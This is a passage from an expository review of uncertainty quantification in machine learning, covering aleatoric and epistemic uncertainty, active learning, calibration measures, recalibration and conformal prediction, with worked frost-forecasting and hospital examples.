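Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods, including a Bayesian network and an ensemble, on a curve with training cases from only one interval. The methods gave similar ranges inside the interval but different ranges outside it, where the ranges depended on each method's built-in assumptions rather than on data.

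*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which introduced evidential networks, reported a significant improvement in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Larger comparisons have since reversed that result. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, by mixing in pictures of textures, plants and animals from elsewhere. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network, and evidential networks were among the worst. When the task was to abstain on photos that the network was likely to misclassify, a single network was highly competitive and did better than evidential networks.

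Detecting unfamiliar inputs well does not show that a method can identify where its model is wrong. Paplhám and colleagues note that the ideal detector compares how common an input is in the familiar and unfamiliar data, and ignores outcomes. To test for error directly, they used 10,000 small photos, each labelled by about fifty people. They treated the shares of labels as the true probabilities and calculated the regret on each photo. They then ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified the photos with high regret. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking for detecting unfamiliar photos that were somewhat similar to the familiar ones, and 0.04 with the ranking for detecting very different ones. Repeating the regret test with new random seeds gave rankings with a correlation of 0.93, so chance does not explain the mismatch. On a set of faces labelled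 with apparent ages, the correlations between the regret and detection rankings were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

### Choosing new data

In active learning, a model trains on a few labelled cases, selects others from an unlabelled pool for people to label, and then trains again. A standard rule, BALD, selects the cases with the highest mutual information. A case scores zero if every ensemble member gives it a 50% probability, so BALD should avoid wasting labels on cases whose outcomes are inherently random.

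The rule's advantage is doubtful in practice. Hofman, Damke and colleagues ran ten rounds of selection on two tabular data sets. No method beat an ordinary network that selected the cases where its two most probable classes were closest in probability, and most did not beat random selection. Total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty. The team suggests that ambiguous cases tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. Ensembles did best on a set of photos, but mainly because they predict better. Even with random selection, they matched the ordinary network using its best selection rule.

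*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier study with some of the same authors, came to a different conclusion. It found that epistemic uncertainty consistently selected the best cases when measured by wrong labels instead of entropy. That measure ignores disagreement that cannot change the answer. If one member predicts 60/40 and another 90/10, both choose the first class, so the score is zero. The two studies used different measures and data, and Hofman, Damke and colleagues warn that rankings can change from one data set to another.

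Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty might not improve the choice of which cases to label. Paplhám and colleagues selected cases by their true regret, which is unknown in practice. On most of their image sets, this did about as well as random selection or worse, and simple scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better. Regret measures the error on one case, but a useful label has to improve predictions for many others. A very odd photo may have high regret, yet labeling it may barely improve predictions for the rest.

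The approach looks more promising when measurements are noisy. If noise varies widely between inputs, a rule based on total variance may keep choosing the noisiest ones, where each new measurement reveals little. Bergna and colleagues found that their two-output networks were usually better at choosing which settings to try next than networks with the same pretrained base that predicted only total variance. The gains were clearest in tuning the training settings of other models, where results are noisy, and smaller on artificial test functions.

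## Can the two kinds be separated, and does a decision need them to be?

Ensembles, Bayesian networks and similar methods produce two numbers for each prediction, which most users read as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some critics object to how these numbers are defined and others to how they are estimated, while defenders reply that the distinction itself is sound. The dispute matters to a decision maker only if knowing the two numbers separately would change what she does.

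### Several quantities under each name

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the confusion to work by Gal and Kendall in 2016 and 2017, which uses "aleatoric uncertainty" for four quantities: the randomness in the process that produces the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and the entropy that would remain in the combined prediction after unlimited data. These can differ a great deal. For example, the noise in the training data can be much larger than the uncertainty that more data would leave. If a model learns a fair coin's bias from a record of tosses, every toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but after enough tosses almost no uncertainty about the bias remains.

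"Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the entropy of the model's parameters, the mutual information between the parameters and the prediction, or how much the prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited new data. These can differ. If a model predicts a + b, and the data show that a + b is 5, the prediction is settled, but the parameters' entropy can still be high because a could be almost anything.

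Mutual information is only an estimate of how far entropy would fall with unlimited data. An observer who considers every bias of a coin equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2, so her total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits is mutual information. Unlimited tosses would leave the entropy of her prediction unchanged if the coin is fair, and would remove the whole bit if it always lands heads. The 0.28 bits is an average over all the coins she considers possible, and it may be far off for the one she has. In simulations with very simple models, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that this error was large after one observation and shrank as the number of observations rose to 1,000. The estimate is therefore least reliable when data are scarce, which is when people most want to know what more data would do.

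### Measuring uncertainty by the loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y, and let p be the decision maker's predictive distribution. Her uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

h[p] = min over a of E[ℓ(a, Y)], with Y drawn from p

For a point prediction under squared error, the best action is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. For a reported distribution under log loss, the best report is p, and its expected loss is the entropy. The choice between variance and entropy as a measure of uncertainty therefore depends on the decision.

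A third measure of uncertainty, based on the fruit grower's decision, counts only the loss she would have avoided by knowing the outcome in advance. That loss is 2,000 if she protects the orchard on a night without frost, and 8,000 if she does nothing and frost comes. With a frost probability of p, her uncertainty is the smaller of 2,000(1 − p) and 8,000p. It peaks at 1,600 when p is 20%, her threshold for protecting, and is only 1,000 at 50%, where entropy is highest. For the neighbour who would pay 5,000 to protect, it peaks at 50%, so the two growers can be most uncertain on different nights even if they use the same forecasts.

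How much of this uncertainty can be reduced depends on the loss, the learning method and how the new data will be collected. If the observer who holds either the red die or the white one keeps rolling it, she will find out which it is, and the variance of her next roll will fall from 0.21 to 0.17 on average. If she instead watches rolls of other dice drawn at random from the same bag, she learns nothing about her own die, and the variance stays at 0.21.

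Bickford Smith and colleagues advise estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty, since nobody has unlimited data. But the estimate uses the current model to simulate the new data, so if the model is poor, the estimate will be too. They therefore recommend testing predictions against outside data before trusting them.

### Conflicting definitions

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICLR Blogposts 2025) collects nine schools of thought on the two terms, and some of their definitions contradict one another even in a tiny example. Suppose a learner knows that the probability of an outcome is either 0 or 1, but not which. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum, because one model is certain the outcome will happen and the other is certain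 it won't. If it is defined as the number of models still possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain out of infinitely many.

A learner who considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely has ruled out nothing, yet her mutual information is only 0.28 bits, against 1 bit for the learner with two models left. Both measures are reasonable, but mutual information describes how much a learner expects to learn from the next outcome, while the number of remaining models describes how much she still has to rule out.

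Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will have some error no matter how much data it is fitted to. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever unlimited data cannot remove, so they count this error as aleatoric. Others count it as epistemic because a more flexible model could remove it. The choice also changes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty when researchers calculate it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

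### Correlated estimates

Kirchhof and colleagues also draw on experiments by Mucsányi and others, who tested twelve methods, including deep ensembles and evidential networks. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.8 for every method and reached 0.999, where 1 means that both put the cases in exactly the same order. Epistemic estimates are supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and aleatoric estimates are supposed to predict where human annotators disagree, but the two did about equally well at both tasks.

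Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable. In a classifier, the two are nonnegative and add up to the total entropy, so both must be near zero whenever the model is nearly certain. A data set with many easy cases and some hard ones will therefore show a positive correlation even if the two estimates differ a lot among the hard cases. Classifiers also tend to give flatter probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, which raises the aleatoric estimate. A correlation of 0.999, though, means either estimate adds almost no information to the other.

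Kirchhof and colleagues cite another objection from Gruber and colleagues, who showed that the width of a prediction interval in a linear model is not the sum of an aleatoric part and an estimation part. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the estimation error one of 4, the total standard deviation is 5, not 7. The variances do add up (9 + 16 = 25), so the objection applies only to widths and standard deviations. The two parts are still linked, because noisier outcomes make the average harder to estimate. With n cases, the standard error of an average is the noise standard deviation divided by √n, so doubling the noise also doubles the standard error.

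### More data or different data

Under the standard definition, more training data removes epistemic uncertainty, and the standard measure of that uncertainty is mutual information. Young proved that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both. The proof uses the hidden switch, whose position determines the outcome at x = 1 but has no effect at x = 0, where all the training cases lie.

A model can only give the outcome at x = 1 a 50% chance. Knowing the switch's position would remove all the doubt, so the mutual information is the whole 1 bit and the aleatoric measure is zero. But no number of cases at x = 0 would reduce the uncertainty, so by the definition it can't be epistemic. It would then have to be aleatoric, even though its aleatoric measure is zero and a single observation at x = 1 would remove it.

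Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data of the same kind.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only if the data come from somewhere else.

Suppose researchers have tested a drug only on adults. Differences in response among adults with identical records create aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about the average effect in adults is sample-reducible, because testing more adults would reduce it. Doubt about whether the drug works in children may be mechanism-reducible, because children could differ from adults in ways that testing more adults would not reveal.

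In a noisier version of the example, the outcome at x = 1 matches the switch only 90% of the time. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats (nats use natural logarithms instead of base 2). Young's bounds imply that ten labelled cases at x = 1 reduce it to at most 0.006 nats, while a million cases at x = 0 don't reduce it at all.

Data can even create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins are flipped independently. One is hidden, and the other decides the outcome. The outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, because knowing the hidden coin would not help predict it. A sensor then reports that the two coins match. There is still 1 bit of uncertainty, but seeing the hidden coin would now reveal the outcome, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

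Few researchers would defend the literal definition, and Young expects them to reply that some data could reduce epistemic uncertainty in principle. In saying so they concede the main point, because they must then specify which data. Young adds that people still follow the literal definition in practice. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by taking more samples from the same source, and researchers validate estimates of it by showing that they shrink as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did. The switch is an extreme case, but a model that has to predict beyond its training data can face a milder form of the same problem.

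Calibration checks would not reveal it. If someone resets the switch at random for each of many such problems, half of the outcomes at x = 1 are 1, so the 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated.

### Agreement that hides ignorance

Young's results also cast doubt on using ensemble disagreement as the epistemic estimate. One concerns networks trained on many simulated problems, as prior-data fitted networks are. In the noisy version of the switch, half the members of a correct ensemble would predict 90% at x = 1 and the other half 10%. But each network minimizes its expected log loss by predicting 50%, the best single forecast. As training continues, every member approaches 50% and the disagreement vanishes, so a user would read all the uncertainty as aleatoric.

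Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 by the end, although the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout. The early figure was not a sound estimate either, because it reflected the networks' random starting weights.

A model with more parameters than training cases can fit the data perfectly in many ways. For linear models of this kind, Young shows that an ensemble's variance at a new input is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the reported epistemic variance, although the data and the true uncertainty are unchanged. Experiments with 60 parameters, 20 training cases and 256 ensemble members matched the formula to within about 2%.

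The experiments are small, and neither setting quite matches an ordinary deep ensemble, which developers tune and stop training early. Young places such ensembles between the two extremes. That is consistent with their good record at flagging unfamiliar photos, since uncertainty estimates can rank photos usefully even when their scale is wrong. But it gives no reason to trust the size of the epistemic estimate without a separate check.

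### The defence of the distinction

Yusuf Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii, Maxim Panov and Eyke Hüllermeier defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning in the title of a 2026 paper. Alamri, Caprio and Brown summarise their argument in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026). Sale and his co-authors argue that which uncertainty is reducible depends on a stated setup, which specifies whether the number of cases, the inputs or the class of models may change. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. They regard the distinction's alleged failures as "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks", including the framework that Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise. In models that predict how a system changes over time, the classification of a source of uncertainty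 likewise depends on the task and the modelling assumptions, according to *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026).

This defence answers several objections. The error of a straight line fitted to a curve is irreducible if the setup allows only straight lines, and reducible if it allows curves. Young's switch is irreducible if all new cases must come from x = 0 and reducible otherwise. On both points, Sale and his co-authors are close to the critics, who also want people to state what may change. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to keep the two words.

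The defence doesn't help someone who has to use the estimates. Even if the distinction is clear in principle, two estimates with a rank correlation above 0.8 may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues also showed that a learned variance includes the model's own systematic error, which restating the setup doesn't remove.

### Deriving the measures from one principle

Alamri, Caprio and Brown try to show that the competing measures are consequences of modelling choices. The usual way to score a model is to draw outcomes from reality and ask how well the model predicted them. They do the reverse, drawing outcomes from the model and asking how plausible those are under the true distribution. Averaged over an ensemble or posterior, the resulting score, called the expected subjective risk, splits into three parts:

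expected subjective risk = grounding + disagreement + average entropy

Grounding is the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth. Disagreement is how far the ensemble members lie from their average, and average entropy is how uncertain the individual members are on average. The loss determines how to measure all three. For classification with log loss, disagreement and average entropy are the terms of the standard entropy decomposition, and with squared error they are the terms of the variance decomposition. The two decompositions are therefore the same identity under different losses.

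The dice example shows what the grounding term adds. The observer's two candidate models give a six a probability of 0.5 and 0.1, with equal weight, so her average prediction is 0.3. Under squared error, the disagreement is 0.04 and the average variance is 0.17. If her die is the red one, the grounding term is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. If the die is one she never considered, which lands on six 90% of the time, the grounding term is 0.36, but the disagreement and the average variance are still 0.04 and 0.17. She can't calculate the grounding term from the other two because it depends on the die's true probability of a six.

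The derivation also explains some disagreements about which measure is best. Some researchers have argued that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should not change if every model's prediction shifts by the same amount. Adopting that requirement in effect means choosing squared error. Alamri and colleagues take a set of predictions spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 and shift it to 0.3 to 0.7. The variance stays the same, but the mutual information falls from 0.030 to 0.027 nats, because a given difference counts for more under log loss when the probabilities are nearer to 0 or 1.

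Alamri and colleagues decline to call disagreement "epistemic" because nothing in its formula refers to learning. They tested the effects of more data and larger models on an artificial problem with a curved boundary between two classes and known true probabilities. A neural network trained on few cases was overconfident. With more cases, its uncertainty rose while its predictions moved closer to the truth, so uncertainty can increase as a model improves. They then trained networks of different sizes on 20,000 cases. Networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, and more data would not have helped. This excess uncertainty vanished in wider networks, so it came from the small networks' limited capacity rather than from noise in the data.

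With only 200 cases, the widest networks were the most confident, but a network of intermediate width was closest to the truth, so picking the model with the lowest uncertainty would have been a mistake.

The principle organises the measures but doesn't make them easier to estimate. Its derivation assumes a target such as the mean or the whole distribution and fails for the median, so the principle doesn't apply to a forecaster who minimises absolute error.

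### Estimates that do behave differently

In some studies, the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty respond to different things. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) built text classifiers that first predict simple attributes, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then use them to predict the final label. Their example of a hard sentence is "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." The model might be unsure because it has seen few hedged phrases, or because competent readers would disagree about the meaning.

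One method estimates epistemic uncertainty as the variance among five prediction heads, small networks that share one large language encoder. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty with an extra output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, with the smallest encoder, the epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the model's errors, and the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". The correlations for an ordinary deep ensemble were 0.20 and 0.35. On texts labelled with 28 emotions, the method's correlations were only 0.09 and 0.18, still higher than the ensemble's 0.06 and 0.11.

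The 0.74 is high partly because the extra output was trained on annotator disagreement, which is also what the test measured. The link between the epistemic estimate and errors is weak everywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two signals cannot merge into one because they come from different parameters, but both depend on the same encoded text and could still rise and fall together. The new method was 68.2% accurate on the reviews, compared with 71.1% for the deep ensemble.

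The probabilistic version of Aardvark Weather is another example. When its developers withheld one satellite instrument's data, the encoder's variance rose sharply while the processor's hardly changed. The two-output networks of Bergna and his co-authors, trained on artificial data that included the noise level of every case, also separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty well enough to improve the choice of experiments.

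In all three studies, the two estimates came from either different training targets or randomness added at different points in the model. Many of the highly correlated estimates in Mucsányi's experiments came from splitting one set of predictions by formula. This suggests that separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires extra information, such as several annotators per case or simulated data with known noise, and that a formula applied after training cannot supply it.

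### One choice, made now

Someone who has to choose an action immediately needs only the total predictive distribution. The two networks that forecast lows of 0°C and 2°C, each with a variance of 3, put the chance of frost at 50% and 12%, which average 31%. If the grower considers them equally credible, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5,000 if the first is right and about 1,240 if the second is, or about 3,100 overall. A single network that gave a 31% chance of frost would lead to the same expected cost and the same decision to protect. This holds for any loss, because averaging the expected losses under each model gives the same result as calculating the expected loss under the averaged distribution.

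However, the total uncertainty has to include the epistemic part. A forecast that reports only the noise will usually be too narrow, and the grower would then act as if one of the networks were known to be right.

People who will not assign a probability to each model are an exception. Under Manski's rule of smallest maximum regret, the grower protects if three models give frost chances of 5%, 10% and 40%, but does nothing if all three give 18%, which is close to the average of the other figures. So disagreement between models matters to her even for a single choice.

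### Gathering data

The split matters when the decision maker can learn something before she acts. Suppose the grower could find out which of the two networks is right, perhaps from a thermometer in the orchard. If the network that gives frost a 50% chance is right, she protects at a cost of 2,000. If the other is right, she does nothing, which costs 1,240 on average. Her expected cost falls from 2,000 to 1,620, so the information is worth up to 380 a night. If one network had given a 31% chance of frost and no other model disagreed, there would be no such information to gain.

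The same information is worth nothing to the neighbour who pays 5,000 to protect, because she does nothing at 31%, would do nothing at 12%, and is indifferent at 50%. The epistemic variance is the same for both growers, so neither can decide from it alone whether to buy the thermometer. They need the expected reduction in their own loss, as Bickford Smith and colleagues propose. Given Young's results, the grower must also ask whether the new readings are relevant to frost in the valley, since another year of records from a warm hillside may be of little use for predicting it.

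Evidence on the standard rules for choosing which data to label is mixed. In the setups that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, BALD, which selects cases by mutual information, led to better models than selecting by total entropy. Hofman, Damke and their co-authors found the reverse on their tabular data. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that BALD works when it does because it tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next few labels. In their simulations, BALD estimated this short-term learning more accurately than the long-run fall in uncertainty.

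### Deferring a case

A model can also defer a case to a person. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of a disease, a wrong decision carries a loss of 100, and consulting a specialist adds a loss of 20. Acting on the model then has an expected loss of 50. If the specialist would be right nine times in ten, deferring is better, with an expected loss of 20 + 10 = 30. If the specialist would also be guessing, deferring is worse, with an expected loss of 20 + 50 = 70. The model's total uncertainty is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether to defer.

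The epistemic part is a better guide if the specialist sees the same record as the model but understands it better. Paplhám and colleagues base their test on this idea, called the epistemic reject option. The model declines the cases with the highest regret, where the best possible predictor with the same inputs would outperform it by the most.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead recommend automating cases where both uncertainties are low, collecting more data where the epistemic part is high, sending cases with high aleatoric uncertainty to a human reviewer, and abstaining where both are high. A reviewer can help with an ambiguous case by asking the patient a question or ordering a test, because new inputs can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but not by only reading the same record. So before deferring, a hospital needs to know what information the specialist has or can get that the model lacks.

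If the only aim is to avoid errors, labeling uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic may be unnecessary. Kirchhof and colleagues describe systems that check whether an input is far from the training data, then check the class probabilities, and abstain if either check fails. They also report that the best estimator for detecting wrong answers was not the best for deciding when to abstain, so developers should test estimators on the task they have in mind.

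### Pooling many cases

The difference matters most when someone adds up many predictions. Suppose a hospital predicts how long each of its patients will stay. Individual stays vary around the true average for similar patients with a standard deviation of 10 days, independently of one another. The model also has an error that is the same for every patient, with a standard deviation of 2 days, perhaps because it learned from another hospital. The standard deviation of the error in the average stay of n patients is

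√(10²/n + 2²)

The noise shrinks because long and short stays cancel, but the shared error does not shrink. The table compares the correct figure with the one a planner would get by treating all of each patient's uncertainty as independent.

| Patients | Noise in the average (days) | Shared error (days) | Correct total (days) | Total if all treated as independent (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
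| 25 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.03 |

The shared error raises the standard deviation for one patient only from 10 to 10.2 days, but it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the total for 1,000 patients. A planner who divided 10.2 by √1,000 would expect the total to be within about 650 bed-days of the forecast 95 times in 100, but the true range is about 4,000 bed-days either way. A well-calibrated spread for each patient does not prevent this mistake. A learned variance that had absorbed the model's error would give a standard deviation of 10.2 days, which is right for each patient but does not show which part of the error is shared.

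Pooling predictions averages out errors that are not shared, and whether errors are shared only partly coincides with whether they are aleatoric or epistemic. Physicists separate statistical uncertainties, which shrink as measurements accumulate, from systematic ones, and Haußmann and colleagues caution against equating statistical with aleatoric or systematic with epistemic. A flu outbreak that lengthens most patients' stays causes aleatoric uncertainty for a model that has no information about flu, but its effect does not average out because it affects the patients together. A model may also overestimate stays on some wards and underestimate them on others, and these epistemic errors partly cancel in the hospital's total.

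An ensemble can help to estimate the shared part. The planner averages each member's predictions over all 1,000 patients and then measures how much these averages differ between members. She needs every member's prediction for every patient, because the spread for each patient does not show whether the same members are high every time. The estimate will still leave out any error common to all members, such as one from training data that came entirely from another hospital. To find such an error, she would have to compare the forecast with the actual average stay of a past group of her own patients.

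## How can stated uncertainty be checked?

Testing stated uncertainty requires comparing many predictions with their outcomes as a group. A single night can't show whether a 31% chance of frost was right, because both frost and no frost are compatible with 31%. A single outcome can't test a predicted spread either, because one outcome has no spread.

Checking a stated probability against how often the event happens takes many cases. If the true chance of frost is 30%, 100 nights will usually bring between 21 and 39 frosts. If the true chance is 35%, the count will still usually fall in that range, so a forecaster who states 30% will usually pass the check. With 1,000 nights, the range narrows to between 27% and 33% of nights. Both ranges assume that the nights are independent, but nights in the same cold spell are not. Errors can also cancel within a group. If a forecaster's probabilities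 are too high for the valley and too low for the hillside, they may look accurate when the grower pools the two.

### Tests of probabilities

A reliability diagram sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

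ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |o_k − p_k|

Here n_k of the N cases fall in bin k, p_k is their average forecast and o_k is how often the event happened. For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually apply the ECE only to the most probable label. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. Chance also pushes it above zero. If each bin holds 50 nights with forecasts near 30%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have an ECE of about 0.05 on average.

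Medical statisticians often fit a curve instead of using bins. They model the outcome as a function of the logarithm of the predicted odds and report an intercept, ideally 0, and a slope, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.72 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 98% would have a true risk of about 94%.

### Tests of ranges and distributions

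The basic test of a range is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. An 80% range should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a method can have correct coverage even if its model is wrong, as long as the range is wide enough to allow for the error. Coverage can also be right at one level and wrong at another. In their comparison of four methods on a curve, coverage was close to correct at all levels inside the training interval, but clearly off for every method once the test included cases outside it.

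The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all probability levels together. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast low was +1°C with a standard deviation of 2°C and the actual low was −1°C, the PIT is 0.16. Over many nights, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the outcome should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile on 10% of nights, below the 20th on 20%, and so on. The forecasts are too narrow if the values pile up near 0 and 1, and too wide if they cluster around 0.5.

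Ensemble forecasters use the rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the sorted members. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, all equally likely if the outcome behaves like one more member. Forecasters also use the spread-skill ratio, which divides the standard deviation of the members by the typical error of their average. The ratio should be close to 1, or slightly less in a small ensemble, because the average of M members is uncertain and its typical error is √(1 + 1/M) times the true spread. The error is therefore 5% larger than the true spread with 10 members and 1% larger with 50.

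Bonev and colleagues used these two tests to judge the spread of FourCastNet 3's forecasts, and the results closely agreed. But both tests average over many days, so an ensemble with the same spread every day could have a ratio of 1 without showing which days were harder to forecast.

### Why calibration is not enough

If frost comes on one night in ten, a forecaster who states a 10% chance every night is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a grower decide which nights to protect her trees. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, make the same point about classifiers that always output the base rate. A forecaster also needs sharpness, meaning probabilities that move away from the base rate when the evidence allows. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a model trained on patients from Graz was relatively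 well calibrated in another cohort, but its predicted risks were all low and close together, so it added little to simple policies such as treating everyone or no one.

Proper scoring rules reward calibration and sharpness together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If the cases fall into groups that received the same forecast, the score splits exactly into three parts:

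Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

where o is the base rate. The first part, reliability, is a penalty for miscalibration. The second, resolution, is a credit for sorting cases into groups whose frequencies differ from the base rate. The third, base-rate uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is.

The table applies this to the yes/no frost forecaster from the cost-loss example. In 1,000 nights with 100 frosts, that forecaster issues 125 warnings, 80 of them followed by frost, and 875 all-clears, 20 of them followed by frost. The last three forecasters in the table warn on the same nights but attach different probabilities.

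| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% for a warning, 0% for an all-clear | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| 64% for a warning, 2.3% for an all-clear | 0 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| 90% for a warning, 30% for an all-clear | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.124 |

The forecaster who states 90% and 30% can tell risky nights from safe ones but still scores worse than the one who always states 10%. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model overestimated risk because its training gave deaths and survivals equal weight. At hospitals outside the training data, its Brier score was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 for a constant forecast at the observed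 death rate.

The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, would not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it, and it is 0.875 for all three forecasters who issue warnings. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart-attack model whose probabilities are all 20 times too low. The model's AUROC is unaffected, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told 2% and might go without preventive treatment.

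Brier scores can be compared only between predictors tested on the same cases. A predictor that always states the base rate scores 0.029 if the event rate is 3% and 0.21 if it is 30%, so a score of 0.05 would be poor for the rare event and excellent for the common one.

### Repairing probabilities after training

Changing 90% and 30% to 64% and 2.3% removes the whole reliability penalty without retraining. Recalibration makes such changes by fitting a correction on held-out cases. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the network's scores by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. For two classes, this takes the T-th root of the odds. With T = 2, a probability of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (odds of 7 to 1). A T below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. The developer picks the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. The order of the classes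 stays the same, so accuracy does too.

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits an intercept and a slope, so it can correct predicted risks that are too high or too low overall. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. Neither method can make a model much better at telling cases apart.

Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested image classifiers on ImageNet photos. One modern network, ConvNeXt, was underconfident, and temperature scaling cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016. More flexible methods reduced it further. On four sets of medical images, though, temperature scaling was more reliable, perhaps because some of those sets are small.

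Logistic recalibration fits only two numbers, but even that takes a fair amount of data. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks to measure how far each prediction was from the truth. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5 was trained on 500 patients, and its predicted risks were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. After logistic recalibration on 100 more patients, who would include only about ten events, the error rose to 3.5 points. Recalibrating on 500 patients kept the error about the same or reduced it slightly. The gains were large only where the original model was poor, and for most models trained on 3,000 patients, recalibration on 500 made the predictions worse.

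Swaminathan and colleagues argue that modellers should find out why a model is miscalibrated before recalibrating it. Suppose a model of cancer recurrence from Hospital A is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two grade tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading method, the original model will soon work better there than a recalibrated one. In one real case, a prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because its developers had taken the family history of every patient in a research trial. Ordinary clinics tend to record only the more serious family cases, so a recorded family history there indicates a higher risk. That explanation applies to any clinic that records family history in the same way, whereas a correction fitted at one clinic may not transfer to another. The advice is harder to follow when the cause is unclear, and Swaminathan and colleagues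 accept that even a partial explanation can justify an adjustment.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a prediction set, which is a range of values or a set of labels built to contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency, even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version, which uses calibration cases held out from training.

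Suppose the grower wants ranges that contain the night's low 80% of the time, and she has records of nine past nights that were not used to train her temperature model.

1. She chooses a score for how badly a prediction fits. Here it is the distance between the forecast and the actual low.
2. She computes the score for each calibration night and sorts the results: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.6°C.
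3. She multiplies the number of nights plus one by the target frequency, rounding up if necessary. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 2.3°C.
4. For a new night, she includes every temperature whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the forecast is +1°C, the range is −1.3°C to +3.3°C.

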